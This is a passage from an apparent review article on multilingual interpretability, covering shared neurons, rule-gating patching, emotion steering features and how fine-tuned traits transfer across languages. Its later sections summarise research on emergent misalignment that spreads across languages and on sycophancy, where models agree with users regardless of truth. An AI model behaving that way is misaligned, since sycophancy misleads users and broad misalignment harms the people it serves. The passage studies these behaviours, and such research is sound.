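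Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy for most relations on 50 new facts about other subjects, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The researchers then translated the new questions into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese. Zeroing the neurons they had found in English lowered accuracy in nearly all of these languages as well. (In Chinese and Japanese the model had less accuracy to lose.)

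If German had its own machinery for finding a company's chief executive, that machinery should have survived. So the languages seem to share at least part of the process. The result doesn't establish whether that part works in English, as Liu and colleagues suggest, or in no particular language. The experiment also provides little evidence about where individual facts are stored. The neurons respond to the relation regardless of the company, so a model could use them in every language and still store Tobias Meister's name in a form that only a German question retrieves.

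Sharing of this kind develops during training. Riemenschneider and Frank looked for neurons that respond to 200 concepts, such as "earthquake" and "joy", in snapshots of BLOOM-560M taken during training. They scored every neuron separately in each language by average precision. Early in training, the scores in different languages had little in common. By the end, two languages shared on average about a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept, compared with less than 1% for two random sets. Most of the overlap was in layers 10 to 17 of 24. It was higher among languages in Latin script, but the Dravidian languages of southern India also resembled one another, although each has its own script.

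They then artificially activated a concept's top 500 neurons and let the model write without a prompt, as Kojima and colleagues had done with language neurons. At step 10,000, activating "earthquake" neurons found with Spanish text led mostly to Spanish text about earthquakes. At step 400,000, it led mostly to English text on the same topic, so the neurons were no longer tied to Spanish. The model presumably used English because there was no prompt to call for another language. Activating neurons found with Swahili text never produced Swahili, so the model can't necessarily express a shared concept in every language.

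None of these studies traces a failed recall through a model. For the dubbing question, researchers could do this by copying states from the successful German run into the failing Japanese one. If copying only the representation of "Brad Pitt" fixed the answer, that would mean the model had failed to recognize the name. If changing only the language signal fixed it, that would be good evidence for a gate.

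### A rule that depends on words, not language

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, came closer to a gate in the strict sense, because their task requires one. Each prompt states a rule, such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. The model has to test the condition and then choose the word.

To separate these steps, they patched the last token's residual stream from prompts in which the rule was reversed. Suppose the original prompt has the number 7, so the condition is true and the answer is "dog". Under the reversed rule, 7 still makes the condition true, but the answer is "cat". If copying a layer from the reversed prompt changes the answer to "cat", that layer carries the chosen word. If the answer stays "dog", the layer carries whether the condition is true.

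In Gemma-3-4B, patching layer 22 of 34 with this prompt never changed the answer, while patching layer 23 changed it 99% of the time. A number below 5 under the reversed rule gave the opposite result, as expected. So the model holds "true" or "false" at one depth and turns it into a word immediately afterward. The researchers repeated the test with the rule in English, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Tamil and Sinhala, and found the condition at nearly the same depth in all six.

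They then trained a single direction at layer 23 that swaps "dog" and "cat" in English prompts. It worked on every held-out prompt. It also transferred to other languages, working on 97 to 100% of Tamil prompts and 99% of Chinese ones, but it rarely transferred to other words, working on about 1% of English prompts whose answers were "fox" and "owl".

The transfer to Tamil is less impressive than it sounds, because the answers were the English words "dog" and "cat" in every language, and a direction that raises "dog" and lowers "cat" should do so whatever language the rule is in. The truth value at layer 22 is the more interesting result for language, but Thavarasa and Sukumar compared only its depth. They patched within each language, so a true condition in English and one in Tamil might still point in different directions. Copying the state from an English prompt into a Tamil one would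 show whether they do.

### Emotion features that work only in English

Presa and Oliveira (2026) describe something closer to a language-locked skill in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. They looked for sparse autoencoder features whose directions, when added to the residual stream, make a model write with a particular emotion. They found one feature for each of 12 emotions using English, then tested these features with prompts in English, French, Spanish and German. A panel of five language models judged which emotion each text expressed.

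In Llama 3.1 8B, nine features worked every time in all four languages. Two, for amusement and satisfaction, partly failed in one language. Two others, for horror and aesthetic appreciation, worked on both English texts but on none of the six texts in the other languages. (These counts add up to 13, so one must be wrong.) With only two texts per feature and language, the partial failures are hard to interpret, but the difference between English and the other languages is clear for horror and aesthetic appreciation.

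The horror feature can probably be explained without a gate. The tokens it promotes most are English word endings such as "-lessly" and "-fulness", which help build words like "relentlessly" but would be of little use in a French sentence. But the satisfaction feature also promotes English endings and still works in most of the languages, so this explanation must be incomplete.

In Gemma 2 9B, 11 of the 12 features produced the right emotion in every language, but the text often switched to English for the name of the emotion. A search for features tied to one language found only one confirmed case, a German feature for calmness whose top token is "still", the German word for "quiet". As with horror in Llama, the feature seems tied to particular tokens.

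### Traits taught in one language

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control because they know which language the model learned a trait in. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* studies models that behave badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. The researchers trained 3.35-billion-parameter Tiny Aya models on such examples in English and tested them in eight languages, including Turkish, Hindi, Hausa and Yoruba. The bad behavior appeared in all eight, most strongly in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with what seems to be a common misalignment direction. This effect is graded, unlike what we would expect from an on-off switch.

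Training a trait away in one language also partly carries over to another. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in English only, to stop agreeing with users regardless of the truth. On a Chinese translation of the test, the model's rate of sycophantic answers fell from 97.5% to 75.2%. The rate fell by 36 points on political questions but only 12 on philosophical ones, so the transfer also depended on the subject.

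*Personality Vector* (2025) trained personality traits into a model using English dialogue, then merged the resulting weight changes into a Korean model and a Chinese one. Both models' personalities shifted in the intended direction, probably because fine-tuning in different languages changes many of the same parts of a model. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned separately on different language pairs and found that they used largely the same neurons. In their neuron use, the fine-tuned models were more similar to one another than to the model they all started from.

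A model can also carry only part of a trained trait into other languages. In *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to act like Socrates, giving brief replies and answering questions with questions. Its replies averaged under six words in all seven test languages, but none of the ten replies in either German or Portuguese contained a question. A preference for short answers may transfer more easily than a habit of asking questions, because questions take different words in each language. The test used only ten prompts per language, so this difference needs to be replicated.

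Models can also show a trait in just one language without any such training. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts prompts on which a model agreed with the user in exactly one language and was neutral or disagreed in all the others. All three models tested had such cases, but only five prompts produced them in all three. If the languages themselves had a stable effect, we would expect the models to share more of these prompts.

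A prompt's content may matter more than its language. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) reports that four models were more sycophantic in Hindi than in English, three of them significantly so. But the Hindi prompts had been adapted to Indian culture. When one of the models was given literal translations instead, its sycophancy stayed close to the English level. This estimate is uncertain and comes from a single model, but it suggests that the models were responding mostly to the situations described. The same mixing of language and culture makes culture neurons hard to tell from language neurons.
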